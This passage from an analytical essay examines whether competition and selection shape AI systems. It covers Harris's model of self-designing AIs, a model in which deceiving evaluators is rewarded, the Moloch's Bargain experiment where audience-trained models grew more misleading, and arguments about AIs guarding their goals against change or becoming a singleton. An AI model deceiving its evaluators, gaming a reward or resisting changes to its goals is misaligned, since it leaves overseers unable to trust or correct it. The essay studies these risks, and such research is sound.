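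An AI that understands how people select AI systems could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI that is already selfish would have a motive to do this, so the objection can't explain how selection would create selfishness. They add that deception could evolve gradually only if it increased over many generations without developers selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

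They do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", meaning AIs that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. But they point out that even then, intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, which would again make selection less blind.

### A tree of self-designed AIs

In Harris's model of self-designing AIs, a design's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its successors. The AIs are therefore domesticated, but they propose the new designs themselves.

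The possible designs form a tree that lineages move through in only one direction, so a lineage never returns to a design it has left. It also need not run out of new designs. Harris calculates that the number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

Mean fitness can fall in such a tree. In the simplest case, each design has only one possible successor, and fitness goes from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/4, and so on. Selection can't prevent the decline because there are never two designs to choose between. Nothing in the model requires an AI to propose successors as fit as itself, and sometimes a less fit generation may be necessary to reach a fitter one.

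When the tree does branch, a design's long-run success depends on all its descendants. Harris measures this success with the lineage exponent,

$$g = \lim_{s\to\infty}\Big(\langle f(0)\rangle\,\langle f(1)\rangle\cdots\langle f(s-1)\rangle\Big)^{1/s}$$

where $\langle f(t)\rangle$ is the mean fitness of the design's descendants t generations later. Suppose design X has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5, while design Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, X's lineage is three times as large as Y's. After five generations, Y's is larger, and it goes on to take over because its exponent is 2 and X's is 1.5. A developer who picked the design with the highest current fitness would have chosen X.

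A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant's does. One poor design decision can therefore cause a lineage to die out even if it keeps improving afterward. In one of Harris's examples, the first design has fitness 1 and every design has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit. The change in fitness is 1/2 in the first generation and halves each generation after that. If a lineage takes the better option first and the worse one second, its fitness is 1.25 and can later approach 1.5. It still dies out, because the lineage that always took the better option approaches 2.

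#### Locked copies

Harris looks for a condition that guarantees high fitness in the long run. If every design has some minimum chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run geometric average of mean fitness is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. But mean fitness can keep fluctuating, so this condition isn't enough.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every design to have a chance of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If reachable fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness then converges to that limit.

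To see why, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the group of locked copies with fitness above 1.9. No lineage leaves this group. Outside it, designs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. Unlocked designs with higher fitness lose at least 10% of their successors to the group, so the successors that stay outside multiply by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Inside the group, at least one line multiplies by more than 1.9, so the group takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so mean fitness approaches 2.

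The population then ends up, at least approximately, with the designs an ideal maximizer would choose from the reachable ones. Almost all of the population has to stop redesigning itself for this to happen, because the locked copies take over. Developers could approximate the condition by reserving part of each system's computing power for exact copies of that system.

If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking all the locked ones. Mean fitness then reaches arbitrarily high values, but the fraction of designs with zero fitness can repeatedly rise to nearly 1 − η.

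High average fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. If one AI in a million still has very low fitness, a population of ten million has ten of them, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Harris shows that expected usefulness converges along with fitness if usefulness is a continuous function of fitness and no AI can do unlimited harm. But usefulness may converge to a low value if the fitness people assign is a bad guide to it.

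#### When deception pays

Suppose an AI's fitness is the sum of a contribution from its real capability and one from its skill at deceiving evaluators:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Harris proves that under η-locking and with bounded fitness, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both rise to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 0.5, total fitness reaches its limit of 10.5 only when both are at their maximum. A small reward for deception therefore leads to as much deception as a large one, though it may take longer.

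This partly answers the charge of circularity, because deception in the model doesn't require a selfish motive. A design that happens to make a better impression on evaluators than it deserves gets more computing power, and so do its successors. But the model assumes that evaluators never learn to detect and penalize deception, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect developers to do both. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether evaluators can keep up with the systems they evaluate.

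The result also depends on deception and capability being independent. If an AI had to divide its computing power between them, with a share e going to deception, its fitness could be 10(1 − e) + 0.5e. This is highest at e = 0, so selection would remove deception even though evaluators rewarded it.

Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which AIs reproduce. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour AIs that deceive people.

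His model leaves out communication between AIs, strategic interaction, coalitions, and any response by AIs and humans to each other's behaviour. A design's fitness never depends on how common other designs are, so the model can't produce the outcomes of Hawk-Dove or Rock-Paper-Scissors. It also excludes merging code from different lineages, which Boudry and Friederich consider an important difference between AI development and typical Darwinian evolution.

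### Training on an audience's choices

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models are trained on their success with an audience. The study used two small open-weights models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

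For each training item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The simpler of two training methods fine-tuned the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, including the reasoning the model had written before it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

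Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on the test items. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content by comparing them with the source material. The results for text feedback were:

| Market | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after | Other harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% | |
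| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% | |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% | Populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% | Populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. They tested the gain in persuasiveness on real people in one case, and it held. People comparing sales pitches from the two versions of Llama preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation.

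The figures in the paper's abstract are easy to misread. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from Llama's simpler training with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from Llama's text-feedback training. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, not that it sold 6.3% more.

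Some of the increases also involve very few messages. If each model wrote one pitch per test product, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% before training, or about 9 pitches, to 1.4% after the simpler training, or about 15. That difference could easily be due to chance. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to about 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers ran the harm checks three times, which shows how consistent GPT-4o's judgments were but not how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

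Harm and success did not always rise together. After the simpler training, Qwen won only 50.1% of its sales contests, so its extra misrepresentation gave it almost no advantage. Llama won more social media contests after both kinds of training while spreading less disinformation. Training on pitches chosen at random would help separate the effect of competition from that of fine-tuning.

The simulated audience saw only the two messages and had no product description or news article to check them against. This setup resembles Harris's case in which deception increases fitness and nobody penalizes it. Real customers can return products, write reviews and stop buying from a company that misled them, though many false claims are never discovered.

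The experiment is evidence about training on a particular reward, not about what happens in a population of AI companies over many generations, because each model learned from choices between its own messages and the audience never adapted. It still illustrates how selection by people can favour traits that harm them, since the audience chose the messages it liked better and in most cases got messages that were more misleading.

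### Can an AI keep a fixed goal?

Even if competition determines how AI systems behave, it might not change their final goals. For example, an AI's only final goal might still be to make paperclips. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor points out that "in principle" is ambiguous, because every combination might be possible but some much more likely than others. She also cites Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

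*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* describes the thesis as the claim that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence. Selection could refute this as a claim about which agents exist, because competition might eliminate intelligent agents with certain goals, but not as a claim about which agents are possible.

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an AI moral. It argues that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence, better models of the world and keeping their options open have an advantage over those with narrow goals. The paperclip maximizer has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes. It must also reject changes to itself that would make it more competitive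 but alter its goal. A rival that simply wants to become more capable avoids both problems.

#### How much does guarding a goal cost?

Suppose one AI doubles its resources every year, and a second would do the same except that guarding its goal lowers its growth rate by 1%. The ratio of the second AI's resources to the first's then halves every 100 years. Even if the second AI starts with 99% of all resources, the first overtakes it after about 660 years.

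But suppose guarding the goal takes a fixed amount of resources. If both AIs start with 100 units and one uses 1 unit a year to guard its goal, however large it grows, its resources level off at about 98.6% of its rival's. An AI that has worked out what "paperclip" means under a new theory of physics can send the answer to all its copies, so this part of the work need not grow in proportion to its resources. Checking every copy for changes would take more resources as the AI grows, but perhaps only a tiny fraction of its total.

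Making paperclips also slows the AI's growth, but the AI can postpone it. If it uses a tenth of its growth for paperclips every year, its resources halve relative to its rival's every ten years. If it instead puts everything into growth until it has no rivals left, it behaves during that time just like an AI that values growth for its own sake, so selection on behaviour can't favour one over the other. It gains resources relative to its rivals by waiting, as the patient traders in Blume and Easley's markets do. If the competition never ends, it may never make any paperclips, even though its goal remains the same.

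The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that many different goals would lead an AI to try to preserve itself and its goal. An AI that wants paperclips can predict that a future version of itself with another goal would make fewer of them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Boudry and Friederich note that this reasoning doesn't depend on natural selection. It requires an AI that has a definite goal, recognizes threats to it and can build successors that share it. A trained system with many narrow motives might have no single goal to protect.

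*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* similarly calls real neural networks messy "kludges" that can't perfectly protect their goals. But if an AI's goal changes while it rethinks its concepts, competition has not removed that goal, and the same change could happen to an AI with no rivals. Critics of the essay add that researchers already knew such changes were a problem, and that the AI could end up with many goals other than a desire for more intelligence.

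The claim that competition wears down fixed goals therefore holds only if rivals persist, their goals differ in ways that are inherited, and guarding a goal keeps slowing growth. The opposing claim requires an AI that can identify and preserve its goal using few resources, and can wait to act on it.

#### Does more intelligence always win?

Other critics object that thinking uses energy and time. Ants are very successful with tiny brains, and simple machines that copy themselves quickly might outcompete more intelligent ones. The essay replies that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the world, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Both sides may be right about different environments, because extra intelligence spreads only if it brings in more resources than it uses.

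Some critics also expect technology to reach a limit beyond which more intelligence would bring no new resources. Harris showed that if fitness has a limit and designs can lock themselves, locked copies eventually take over, so selection favours agents that never change. Their goals could be anything compatible with the highest fitness. If fitness has no limit, better designs can keep replacing the locked ones, which is closer to what the essay predicts.

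The essay also lists evidence that would count against its argument. One example is increasingly capable models that keep their training targets even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another is agents with narrow goals that regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

#### An AI without rivals

An AI with a fixed goal might only have to win the competition with other AI systems once. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If the AI became that agency, no rival could outcompete it.

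*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to its argument. It answers that a singleton still has to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants, all of which takes intelligence. But these are reasons for a singleton to stay intelligent, and it can do so in order to make paperclips. The paper also cites Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds and later fell apart. Those empires had foreign rivals, and new people ran them in every generation, so they are weak evidence about an AI that can copy itself exactly.

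The singleton's own copies are a greater threat to its goal. If it spreads through space by copying itself, and some copies change in ways that make them multiply faster, selection begins again among the copies. The goal then survives only if the singleton finds and stops the altered copies before they become too numerous, which would be harder if signals took years to reach them.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that competition might gradually eliminate everything people care about, and that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits selection favours. The result would depend on what whoever sets the policy wants, just as the result of domestication depends on what the breeder wants.
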